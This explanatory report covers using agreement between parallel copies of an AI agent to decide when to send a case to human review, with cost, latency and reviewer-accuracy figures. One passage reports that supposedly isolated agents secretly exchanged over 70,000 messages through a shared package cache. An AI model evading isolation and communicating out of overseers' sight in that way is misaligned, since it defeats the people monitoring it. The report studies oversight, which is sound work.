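Rewording the prompt is easier than adding a second model, but it makes little difference. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Three programs written under the same instruction achieved 41% of the gain expected if their errors were independent, compared with 44% for programs written under different instructions.

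Mehta tried to prevent the misreading by making agents explain the bug and their planned fix before their first edit. The share of runs that passed the tests fell from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and rose from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. An agent that has misunderstood the report can still give a clear explanation based on that misunderstanding. Every run received the same instruction, so this experiment does not show whether copies with different prompts would disagree more often.

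In all the programming experiments, the copies received the same information about the task. An older example suggests that varying that information could help. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which engineers independently wrote two specifications and found faults in them by comparing them before programming began. In another project, one person wrote all the specifications in three different languages, and Knight and Leveson call that independence "syntactic only".

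Changing the refund agent's prompt or switching one copy to another company's model doesn't remove the shared source of error, because every copy still reads the outdated policy page. But if one copy reads the payment team's current rules instead, it can arrive at a different amount and set off the trigger. The two sources would have to match whenever both are up to date, or the shop would get constant false alarms.

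### Checks that do not rely on agreement

A test can expose a wrong patch no matter how many copies produced it. The benchmark's tests rejected all 95 patches from GPT-5's 19 silent failures. But people who knew the correct fix wrote those tests, and a developer with a new bug rarely has such a test, as Mehta acknowledges.

Asking the agent to write the test is a poor substitute. When Mehta told GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before editing any code, its success rate barely changed, from 44.4% to 44.0%, while the average run grew from 10.5 to 17.2 steps. Silent failures fell from 19 to 16. Success rose by 4 to 6 percentage points on three of the five projects and fell by 8 to 10 points on the other two. Mehta attributes the losses to time spent writing tests for difficult bugs. The tests may also help less when they repeat the agent's misunderstanding of the task. In the Astropy case,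 an agent that thinks the task is to add a warning would write a test that checks for the warning, and its wrong patch would pass.

Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers. They cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures. Tests also missed faults in the coding-agent version of the missile experiment, where all 48 programs passed 200 tests but 21 later failed.

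Using a second model as a judge brings back the problem of correlated errors. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and compared the grades with the true answers. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was especially large for models from the judge's own company.

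A useful check on the refund agent needs information that the agent did not supply. The payment system could reject any refund larger than the original price, but it would still allow either 40 or 55 dollars for the lamp. A program that calculates the shipping deduction from a table of rules could catch an error caused by the outdated page, as long as somebody keeps the table up to date. If the program could calculate every refund, the shop would not need an agent to work out the amount, so the check is most useful when fixed rules cover only part of the task, such as the shipping deduction, and the agent has to judge the rest, such as whether a scratch on the lamp counts as damage.

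## What does it take to run several copies in a live system?

Three copies of the refund agent with a working payment tool would send the customer three refunds. Yagubyan lists duplicate emails and conflicting calendar events among the dangers of rerunning an agent. Most of the experiments described so far avoided the problem by using fixed documents, simulated tools or throwaway copies of a software project. A live system needs similar protection, and its designer also has to stop the copies from influencing one another and pay for the extra runs.

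### Preventing three refunds

Running several copies is easiest when the task's whole environment can be duplicated, as with a software project. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the company's coding agent, Codex, runs each cloud task in its own container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs. The container holds the chosen version of the project, and the agent has no internet access unless the user turns it on. A copy of the agent could delete every file in its container without harming the real project. A shop could likewise give each copy a snapshot of its order database, but it can't duplicate the bank or the customer.

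Another option is to let the copies read real data but replace every tool that changes something. The replacement for the payment tool would record "refund 40 dollars on this order" and return a message that the refund has gone through. This works well when the payment is the last step, since nothing later depends on the invented reply. If the payment comes earlier, the reply can mislead the agent. The real payment service might have rejected the refund because the customer's card had expired, and a copy told that the refund succeeded won't look for another way to send the money.

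Reading data can have side effects too. Opening an email may mark it as read, a one-time link works only for the first copy that opens it, and a paid database charges for each copy's lookup.

If the copies can only propose actions, a separate program has to carry out the chosen one. For the lamp, this commit step could work as follows:

1. Each copy searches the order, reads the policy and submits a proposal with an order number and an amount.
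2. The program puts the proposals into the same format and compares them. If they differ, the trigger fires before any money moves.
3. If they match, the program reads the order again, in case a clerk has refunded the lamp by phone in the meantime.
4. The program sends one refund request with an idempotency key.

Only this program should hold the password for the payment service, so that a copy that ignores its instructions still can't pay anyone.

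An idempotency key is an identifier that makes a repeated request take effect only once. The payment service stores the key with the result of the first request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again. The program can therefore safely resend a request if the connection fails before it learns whether the refund went through. The key has to come from the task, for example from the order and return numbers. If each copy made up its own key, the service would treat the three requests as unrelated and pay all of them.

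An idempotency key can't replace comparing the copies' requests before any of them is carried out. If three copies with live payment tools request 40, 40 and 55 dollars under the same key, the service pays whichever amount arrives first, and the disagreement is discovered only after the money has been sent.

Some tasks need a real action halfway through. For example, an agent may have to cancel a subscription before the billing system will calculate the refund. The copies can pause before the cancellation while the program compares their proposals, cancels once, and gives every copy the result. After that, all the copies share the same history, even any that proposed a different action. Their later agreement is weaker evidence that cancelling was right, because no copy tried an alternative.

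Almost none of these methods work in a live phone negotiation with a supplier. The copies can't each have their own supplier, a simulated one may not react like the real one, and an idempotency key can't take back a spoken offer. The system could in principle compare the copies' proposed next sentences before speaking, but the supplier would have to wait in silence each time for the slowest copy to finish. An agent that steers a moving machine has the same difficulty. For such tasks, a monitor that reads a single run is more realistic.

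### Keeping the copies independent

Coding tools often separate parallel agents with Git worktrees. A worktree is a separate folder with its own files and branch that shares the project's history with the main copy, according to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. Edits in one worktree don't affect the files in another. The code editor Zed lets users choose whether to isolate each agent. Zed's *Multiple Agents, One Editor* says some tasks can share the current files, while others should have a worktree.

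Copies that work on separate files may still share a database. The help page *Worktrees* for Cursor, another code editor, gives example configurations that copy the same settings file into every new worktree. One of them then runs commands that change a database's structure. Such settings files often contain the database's address. If this one does, all the copies change the same database, and one copy's tests may fail because another has just renamed a column.

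Sharing data between copies can make them disagree or agree when they otherwise wouldn't. If the first copy sets the order's status to "refund pending", the next may conclude that there is nothing left to refund, which causes a false alarm. If the first copy instead leaves a note of the amount it proposes, the copies will agree too often. Suppose again that the agent proposes 40 dollars, the correct amount, in 70% of its runs and 55 in the rest. Three independent copies all propose 55 in 2.7% of cases. If the second and third copies each adopt the first one's amount half the time and otherwise work it out for themselves, all three propose 55 in 12.7% of cases. The overall agreement rate rises from 37% to 63%, so the system looks more reliable even though undetected errors are nearly five times as common.

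Different kinds of cache have different effects on agreement between copies. Mehta notes that the provider's prompt caching, which stores the model's processing of text it has already read, affects speed but not the probabilities of different answers. A cache of complete replies would give every copy the same text, so the agreement score would be 1 on every task. A cache of tool results gives the copies identical information, which makes their decisions easier to compare, but it can also pass the same outdated policy page to all of them.

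Agents can also get around the isolation themselves. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents for the evaluation organisation METR. They found that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, mainly by creating folders in the cache of a shared package store.

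### What the extra runs cost

Running k full copies costs k times as much as one run. Mehta puts the price of three runs on a HotpotQA question at $0.03 to $0.15, depending on the model, so two extra copies cost $20 to $100 per 1,000 questions. For Claude, answering only when all three runs agree avoids about 110 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Each wrong answer avoided therefore costs 18 to 91 cents, not counting the work of handling the questions left unanswered.

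Programming tasks are longer, and their length depends heavily on the model. In Mehta's SWE-bench experiment, an average run took 10.5 steps for GPT-5, 53.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. Three copies of GPT-5 would take about 32 steps in total, fewer than a single run of Claude, though a step doesn't cost the same for every model.

Stopping the extra copies early makes them much cheaper. If one run continues to its end at step L and the other k − 1 copies stop at step n, the total is

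1 + (k − 1) × n / L

runs, counted in steps. Four extra copies stopped at step 5 of 50 bring it to 1.4 runs. For Mehta's factual questions, which take about five steps, four extra copies stopped at step 2 would bring it to 2.6. The saving is thus largest on long tasks, but agreement at step 2 predicted almost nothing in Mehta's data.

Counting steps may overstate the cost of short copies, because the model rereads a growing record at every step. Suppose each step adds the same amount of text and the provider charges full price for all of it. Step 1 then costs one unit, step 2 costs two, and so on, so five steps cost 15 units and fifty cost 1,275. Four five-step copies would therefore add about 5% to the bill for a fifty-step run, rather than the 40% that counting steps would suggest. Long instructions at the start of the task raise the copies' share of the bill, since every copy has to read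 them in its first step.

A designer can also start with two copies and run a third only when it could change the decision. If the first two copies disagree on a share d of tasks, and a third runs only on those tasks, each task takes 2 + d runs on average. In the shop's invented figures, all three copies agreed on 70 of 100 requests, two agreed on 24, and none agreed on 6. The odd one out is among the first two copies in two thirds of the 24 cases, or 16, so d is (16 + 6) / 100, or 0.22.

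| Scheme | Average runs | Refunds paid without review, out of 100 | Wrong refunds among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, pay if they match | 2 | 78 | 9.3 | 12.0% |
| Third copy if the first two differ, pay if any two match | 2.22 | 94 | 16 | 17.0% |
| Third copy if the first two match, pay if all three match | 2.78 | 70 | 6 | 8.6% |
| Three copies at once, pay if all three match | 3 | 70 | 6 | 8.6% |

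Running a third copy only when the first two disagree gives the same decisions as running three copies every time and accepting any majority. A trigger that requires unanimity should instead run the third copy only when the first two match, because a third answer can't restore agreement once two differ. This averages 3 − d runs per question, where d is the share of questions on which the first two copies disagree. In Mehta's data, three copies were unanimous on 54% to 65% of questions. That puts d between 0.24 and 0.46, so majority voting, which averages 2 + d runs, would have needed 2.2 to 2.5 runs per question.

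Prompt caching lowers the price further when the copies share a long opening, such as the shop's instructions and tool descriptions. Let f be the share of a run's cost that goes on reading this opening for the first time, and r the provider's discount on cached text. If the later copies find the opening in the cache, k copies cost

1 + (k − 1)(1 − f r)

runs. With f at 20% and a 90% discount, three copies cost 2.64 runs instead of 3. The saving is modest because the discount doesn't cover the text that the model writes, and the copies share less and less of the record as they diverge. Timing matters as well. Three copies launched at the same instant may all miss the cache, so it can be worth starting one slightly ahead of the others. A designer who varies the copies to expose shared errors gives up some of the discount, since different models can't use each other's caches and a prompt that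 differs from its first line has no shared opening to store.

### Waiting for the slowest copy

A system that compares finished runs has to wait for them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, measured how far apart parallel runs finish. Their system, M1-Parallel, starts several teams of agents on the same task. In each team, one agent plans and directs the others, which browse the web, read files, or write and run code. They tested it with the older model GPT-4o on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions with three levels of difficulty. With three teams, the average finishing times in seconds were:

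| GAIA level | First team | Second team | Third team | Third team compared with the average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 202 | 301 | 44% longer |
| 2 | 209 | 311 | 474 | 43% longer |
| 3 | 360 | 478 | 622 | 28% longer |

The delay depends on the trigger. If two matching answers are enough, the system can stop the third team when the first two to finish agree. The second team to finish takes slightly less time than the average team, so the check adds no delay on those tasks. If all three answers must match, the system has to wait for the third team unless the first two disagree, in which case it can trigger a review or retry immediately. Starting the third team only when needed saves money but adds the time of a full run to the tasks that need it.

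M1-Parallel's early-stopping mode avoids the wait by accepting the first answer and shutting down the other teams. With three teams, it was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as a single team and solved about as many tasks, at 1.7 to 1.8 times the cost. Five teams were 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast and cost 2.2 to 2.6 times as much. The cost grows more slowly than the number of teams because the others stop when the fastest finishes.

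This mode gives up the agreement signal because the first answer arrives before there is anything to compare it with. The fastest run may also have skipped something. In the lamp case, the copy that skips the policy would probably finish first. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a team looking up the birthplaces of US presidents gave up partway through a long, repetitive search and answered wrongly. On GAIA as a whole, such shortcuts didn't reduce the number of tasks solved. A system that only needs a quick draft could show the first answer at once and withdraw it if the other copies disagree, but it would then have to run every copy to completion.

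M1-Parallel also has a mode that waits for all the teams and has a language model read their records and write a final answer. With three teams, it solved three more of the 53 level 1 tasks than a single team, five more of the 86 at level 2, and one more of the 26 at level 3. This cost 2.5 to 3.4 times as much as running a single team. With five teams, the gains over a single team were three, seven and one. The model that wrote the final answer often did better than a majority vote, but it sometimes missed a correct answer that one of the teams had found. This mode always returns an answer, however much the teams disagree.

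Two design details matter to anyone adding a trigger. When a team fails, the system stores its plan and record in a memory shared by all teams, and uses them to write the next plan. This may help a team avoid repeating a mistake, but it also means the final answers are no longer independent. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking for a different plan for each team. On the level 1 tasks, this was not clearly better than repeating the same request, which was faster and cheaper.

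Parallel copies also need enough hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-32B on a single graphics processor, which didn't have enough memory for parallel requests, so the requests had to queue. The researchers therefore estimated the speed of parallel teams from separate runs. A company that hosts its own model on one such processor would wait roughly three times as long for three copies as for one, rather than 1.4 times.

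### Do coding products act on disagreement?

Parallel attempts at the same task are already an ordinary feature of coding tools. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists a setting, "best-of-N", that makes Codex attempt a cloud task up to four times. The default is one attempt. OpenAI labels the command experimental and still listed the setting in September 2026. The user picks the result, as Gülen (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task* when OpenAI was testing the feature. *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, also notes that "selection remains manual" and shows how to view the changes from each attempt separately.

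Users can write their own scripts to choose among the attempts. A script in *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (Vaughan, 2026) keeps an attempt that passes the project's integration tests and stops with an error if none does. That error could prompt someone to look at the task, but it would not occur if four attempts all passed the tests while doing different things.

Cursor offers a command that gives the same task to several models, each in its own worktree. The user compares the results, picks one and decides whether to bring it into the main project. Digital Applied, a marketing company, claims on its blog that Cursor also evaluates the runs and recommends the best one, but Cursor's page on worktrees doesn't mention this. Ubuntu's *How to use workshops with AI agents* describes a similar exercise with agents from different vendors. Claude Code and Copilot build the same small web application,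 and the developer combines the best parts of both.

Claude Code's tools for parallel work are mostly designed to divide a job among agents, not to repeat it. Anthropic warns that running several agents at once multiplies token usage. The closest match to Mehta's scheme is dynamic workflows, in which a script coordinates the agents. According to MCP Directory's *Running Claude Code agents in parallel*, which summarises Anthropic's comparison of the options, this feature suits jobs where the user wants findings "cross-checked against each other". A developer could write a script that runs three copies and calls a person when their results differ, but would have to write the comparison and set the threshold.

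None of these documents describes a built-in trigger that measures disagreement between attempts and requests a review or starts a retry. The documents are public and cover coding tools, so a vendor may use such a trigger internally, and products for customer service or office work may differ. In the documented features for repeated attempts, the user normally looks at the results of every task, whether or not the attempts agree. The copies give the user a choice of solutions but don't reduce the number of tasks that need attention.

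The products do have a step where a disagreement trigger could be added. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes an approval policy that controls when the agent must stop and ask before acting. Codex can request approval for a tool call labelled as having side effects, and always does for one labelled as destructive. Because the request depends on the type of action, a routine refund and a doubtful one would both wait for a person. A developer could add Mehta's scheme at this step by having copies propose the action and requesting approval only when their proposals differ.

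## When should disagreement send a case to a human reviewer?

An approval request takes a clerk's time whether or not the agent was wrong, so a system should make one only when the expected saving exceeds that cost. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong given how far the copies agree, L the loss from an error, c the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects it, and R the cost of a review. The rule is to review when

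p × c × L > R

Suppose that a review costs 8 dollars and the clerk corrects 80% of wrong answers. In the shop's invented figures, the agent was wrong on 10 of the 24 requests where two copies out of three agreed, so p is 42%. For the lamp, an error means paying 15 dollars too much or too little, so a review would save about 5 dollars (0.42 × 0.8 × 15), which is less than it costs. If the copies split the same way over whether to refund a 500-dollar sofa, a review would save about 167 dollars.

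DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler rule, in which the agent escalates when its chance of being right is below 1 − R/L. This treats the person as always right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after the review. If r is the chance that the answer is still wrong afterwards, a review pays when

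(p − r) × L > R

This form also covers reviewers who change correct answers to wrong ones. If a reviewer does this to a share b of correct answers, r is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)b. When b is zero, the condition reduces to the first rule.

The cost of a review is the easiest number to find. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, multiplies the review time by the reviewer's hourly rate. At 30 dollars an hour, a 16-minute review costs 8 dollars. Estimating the chance of an error requires checked cases.

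### What would a reviewer's workload look like?

Mehta's results for three copies show how many cases a reviewer would receive if the system accepted only unanimous answers. The table scales them to 1,000 questions per model. The counts are calculated from published averages, and nobody reviewed these questions.

| Model | Questions to review | Wrong answers among them | All wrong answers | Share of wrong answers reviewed | Error rate, reviewed | Error rate, accepted |
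|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 382 | 103 | 178 | 58% | 27% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 448 | 133 | 199 | 67% | 30% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 462 | 175 | 244 | 72% | 38% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 353 | 105 | 277 | 38% | 30% | 27% |

For Claude, reviewing 38% of the questions covers 58% of the errors. For Gemini, reviewing 35% of the questions covers 38% of the errors, which is barely better than picking questions at random.

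Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 50 dollars, with the same 8-dollar review and 80% catch rate. A review pays when the chance of an error is above 8 / (0.8 × 50), or 20%. Claude's error rate is above that level on the flagged questions and below it on the accepted ones. Reviewing the flagged questions costs 3,056 dollars and avoids about 4,100 dollars of losses. Reviewing the 618 accepted questions as well would cost another 4,944 dollars and avoid only about 3,000 dollars of losses.

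Gemini's error rate is above 20% on both the flagged and the accepted questions, so every answer merits review and running extra copies doesn't change that decision. If nobody checks the error rate on the accepted questions, the flagged ones look like the right ones to review.

The result for Claude depends heavily on the reviewer's accuracy. Reviewing the flagged questions loses money if the reviewer catches less than 60% of the errors. It also loses money if the reviewer catches 80% but wrongly changes more than about 7.5% of the correct answers, which is a real danger because 279 of the 382 flagged answers are correct.

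### Limited time, high stakes and target error rates

A team that can't review every flagged case has to rank them, and ranking by degree of disagreement would have helped with Llama but not with Gemini. Mehta also reports results for accepting any answer that at least two of three copies share, so partial disagreement can be separated from complete disagreement. Llama was wrong on about 27% of the questions where exactly two copies agreed and 56% of those where all three differed. A reviewer with time for only the completely divided questions, 175 in every 1,000, would see 40% of Llama's errors. Gemini was wrong on 34% of the questions where two copies agreed and 24% of those where all three differed, so starting with the most divided questions would have been worse than picking flagged questions at random. Only about 29 of the 200 questions completely divided Gemini's copies, so the reversal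 may be due to chance.

Risk alone is also a poor basis for ranking if some errors do more harm or are harder to fix. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking cases by the chance of an error, what a reviewer can do about it, its impact and the effort needed to check the case. In the paper's test, with enough time to review 20% of cases, ranking by risk alone did almost as well as this fuller ranking on the main measure of exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

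A backlog raises the real cost of a review, because every minute spent on one case delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) treats the length of the review as a choice. Let θ be the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, including the delay it causes, K the loss from an error that escapes, and κ the rate at which checking reduces the chance of an error. The expected cost of spending r minutes on a case is

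θr + K p e^(−κr)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that checking is worthwhile only if p is above θ / (κK). Above that level, the best length is

(1/κ) × ln( pκK / θ )

minutes. Suppose that each minute removes about 10% of the remaining risk (κ = 0.1), an escaped error costs 50 dollars and a minute costs 50 cents. The minimum p is then 10%, and Claude's flagged questions deserve about ten minutes each and its accepted ones two. On a busy day, when delays push the cost of a minute to a dollar, the minimum rises to 20%. The flagged questions then get three minutes and the accepted ones none. A fixed agreement threshold can't make that adjustment.

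The cost of an error matters even more. With an 8-dollar review and an 80% catch rate, the unanimity rule changes what Claude's operator should do only if an error costs between about 37 and 82 dollars. Below 37 dollars, even the flagged answers aren't worth reviewing, and above 82 dollars, the accepted ones are worth reviewing too. For Gemini, the range is about 34 to 38 dollars. Outside these ranges, the operator can make the same decision without running any copies.

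*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting files, sending emails or making purchases. Mehta's numbers support this when mistakes are expensive. If an error costs 1,000 dollars, a review is worth its cost whenever the chance of an error is above 1%, and every model's error rate stayed well above that even when all three or all five copies agreed. But many irreversible mistakes, such as a typo in an email, do little harm, and reviewing every email would use up attention that a reviewer could spend on payments.

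Some organisations start from a tolerable error rate and choose the most lenient threshold that meets it. In Mehta's data, only GPT-5 with five unanimous copies kept errors among accepted answers below 10%, at 9.8%, and more than half of the questions would go to review. Requiring less agreement among more copies can be cheaper. Claude's accepted answers were 87.8% accurate both when three out of three copies agreed and when at least four out of five did, but the second rule accepted 67.3% of questions instead of 61.8%. That means 55 fewer reviews per 1,000 questions, which at the costs above saves about 210 dollars in reviews and errors combined. The two extra copies cost 20 to 100 dollars.

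### Why check cases where the copies agree?

A threshold set for one model on one mix of tasks may not suit another. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither model size nor architecture predicted where this point fell. Each model judged its own prediction rather than comparing parallel runs, but Mehta's unanimity rule, which does compare runs, also worked much better for Claude than for Gemini.

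Telling a model the costs of wrong actions and escalations can help it escalate more sensibly. GPT-5-mini went from making the cost-optimal choice 64.7% of the time to 87.1% when the prompt said that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation and the model had more room to reason. Fine-tuning made Qwen3.5-9B almost perfect, but by then the task was to read the stated accuracy and multiply the error rate by the cost ratio. An ordinary program can do that calculation with a measured error rate for each level of agreement, and can use new costs without retraining.

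The measured error rates still go out of date. A new refund policy can make the agent wrong on requests where its copies have always agreed, and the number of alarms may not change. A drop in alarms may mean that the agent has improved, or that a setting has made the copies nearly identical, as happened in Mehta's first Gemini runs.

Reviewing only the flagged cases can't reveal these problems, because all the consistent errors are in the cases where the agent's copies agree. Somebody therefore has to check a random sample of those cases too. If 12 of 100 sampled answers are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 20%. A sample of that size would expose a model that behaves like Gemini, but it could easily miss a rise from 12% to 15%.

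At 8 dollars each, 100 checks cost 800 dollars, which is most of the roughly 1,050 dollars that the flagged reviews save per 1,000 of Claude's questions. Spreading those checks over 10,000 questions makes them affordable but delays the warning. It makes sense to check more heavily after a change of model, prompt or policy.

The reviewer doing these checks has to work out the answer independently, because a quick look at the agent's proposal will miss some errors and make the agent appear more accurate than it is. Mixing the sampled cases in with the flagged ones would also help, so the reviewer can't assume a case is safe because the copies agreed.

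### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The 80% catch rate was an assumption, and recent experiments suggest it is optimistic for agents' work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that passed the visible checks. The participants knew those checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

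In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the code beyond running the required checks. In 23 cases, though, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, the participant ran a test that exposed the defect but misread the result. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

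If reviewers caught only 39% of errors, the decision about Claude would change. When an error costs $50 and a review costs $8, p would have to be above 41% for review to be worth its cost, and in Mehta's data only Llama's completely divided questions reach that level. The experiment may understate how many errors a warned reviewer would catch, because nothing marked the defective tasks as suspicious. When the checks failed and a comment explained why, participants readily saw that the code was faulty. A disagreement alarm falls between these two conditions, since it tells the reviewer that something may be wrong but not which copy is right.

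Reviewers do much worse when they have to approve many actions in a row. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a practice environment. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

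The same post reports that an automatic classifier blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic was arguing for using that classifier by default, and people may be less careful in a practice environment than with their own files. Despite these caveats, the testers stopped just six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so asking a tired reviewer to approve everything an automatic check had passed would have added very little.

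Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which proves little on its own because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, and a model graded the sessions.

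An approval prompt can be worthwhile even with a 13.6% catch rate if the review is quick. At $30 an hour, a 12-second glance costs 10 cents, so if an error costs $50, the glance saves more than it costs whenever the chance of an error is above 1.5%. A 16-minute review with the same catch rate would cost more than it saves, however likely an error is.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect results like these to older research on automation. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias, and they pay less attention to a system that is usually right. Repeated prompts lead to "approval fatigue", and people who stop doing the work themselves lose the skills they need to check it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training reviewers to notice fatigue, rotating them, and having them practice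 their skills. The random sample of agreed cases could help the clerk stay in practice, since it includes some ordinary refunds to work out.

A trigger that fires less often should reduce fatigue, but 73% of Claude's flagged answers would still be right. Attention may also fade quickly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

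People can supervise an agent without approving each action. According to Anthropic usage data reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, new Claude Code users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They can interrupt it because they are watching the work, whereas a clerk who receives only flagged refunds can't interrupt the agent on the others.

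An organisation can measure its own catch rate instead of borrowing one from these studies. The shop could occasionally send its clerks refunds it knows are wrong, without paying them out, and record the share they correct. Its review rule should then use that share.

### What should the reviewer see?

The simplest screen shows one proposed amount and a button to approve it. It is also the riskiest, because people are more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own, as Mitchell and colleagues note. In the lamp case, a clerk who sees only "refund 40 dollars" has no reason to think about shipping.

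Showing both amounts lets the clerk focus on whether the 15-dollar deduction applies. This could address the main weakness that Dissanayake and colleagues observed. In one of their tasks, the agent's code ignored refunds when totaling a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. Two copies that handled refunds differently would have pointed the reviewer to that test. The screen should probably leave out how many copies chose each answer, since a two-to-one vote could steer the clerk as strongly as a single proposal.

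The rival answers may all be wrong. On HotpotQA's hardest questions, Mehta counted 69 combinations of model and question with at least four different action sequences. In 42 of them, none of the ten runs was scored as correct. A reviewer who could only choose among the copies' answers would have had to pick a wrong one. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a better set of options in the agent framework LangChain, where the reviewer can approve, edit or reject a tool call. The clerk needs the edit option to enter an amount that no copy proposed.

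A record of 50 steps takes time to read, and the divergence point gives the reviewer a place to start. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats locating an error in a computer-using agent's work as a problem in its own right. For the lamp, the screen could show that one copy proposed a payment without opening the refund policy, and link to the policy. But the first difference may be harmless, and an error that all the copies made before they split won't appear there.

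The shop could also hide the agent's answers until the clerk has worked out the refund. This avoids anchoring but loses most of the time the agent was meant to save, so it suits large payments better than small ones. None of these studies compared such screens for copies that disagree. The closest evidence is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its permission requests. People may engage more with a whole plan than with a single command, but they may also reject a plan because they have changed their mind about what they want.

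### Asking the user instead

Sometimes the reviewer can't know the answer because the request is unclear. Suppose a customer who bought two lamps writes, "I'd like to return the lamp." One run picks the desk lamp and another picks the floor lamp. A reviewer would also have to guess, but the customer can say which lamp they meant in one reply.

In Yagubyan's office tasks, vague requests lowered argument consistency by 28%, a larger effect than the choice of model had, which suggests that they are a common source of disagreement. For the vague request about tomorrow's meetings, any run that looked up the calendar passed, whatever else it did, so a reviewer would have had little to correct. Yagubyan advises developers to make requests clearer before they switch models.

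*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of agents built on language models asking for help. Mehta cites it for applying conformal prediction to robot planning. A conformal method can return a set of actions that the calibration data doesn't rule out. If only one action is left, the robot can carry it out, and if there are several, it can ask a person to choose. Copies of an agent produce a similar set, such as the two lamps to offer the customer, but without the statistical guarantee.

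*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent ask for clarification when it is unsure what the user means, and request approval when an action is irreversible or expensive. Agents already ask more often on harder tasks, according to Anthropic data in the *Singapore Consensus*. But an agent that decides by itself whether to ask may not notice that a request has a second meaning. Comparing parallel runs can reveal that meaning if at least one run interprets the request that way.

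The system then has to tell an unclear request from a mistake. One way is to have each copy state which order it thinks the customer wants to return and why before it proposes an amount. If the copies name different lamps, the question goes to the customer. If they name the same lamp but propose 40 and 55 dollars, the case goes to the clerk, because the customer doesn't decide whether the shop deducts shipping. (Most customers would happily confirm the 55 dollars.)

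Each question delays the refund, and a customer who has to answer three may give up. The review rule also applies to questions if c is the chance that the answer settles the matter and R is the harm from the delay and annoyance.

### Do some users get sent to review more often?

Even if a trigger improves average results, some groups may benefit less than others. Mehta warns that a filter based on agreement may withhold answers mainly from underrepresented groups, such as people who write in a minority language, and recommends measuring results for each group separately. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that withholding uncertain answers can widen the accuracy gap between groups while raising average accuracy, so checking only the average can miss the problem.

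For example, suppose the shop has 900 customers who write in English and 100 who write in a language the agent handles less well.

| Customers | Requests | Wrong without a check | Copies all agree | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 140 (15.6%) | 600 | 40 (6.7%) |
| Other language | 100 | 30 (30%) | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 170 (17%) | 630 | 49 (7.8%) |

The overall error rate on accepted requests falls by more than half, but it doesn't fall at all for customers who write in the other language, because the copies handling their requests agree on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. These customers also wait for a clerk in 70% of cases, compared with a third for everyone else.

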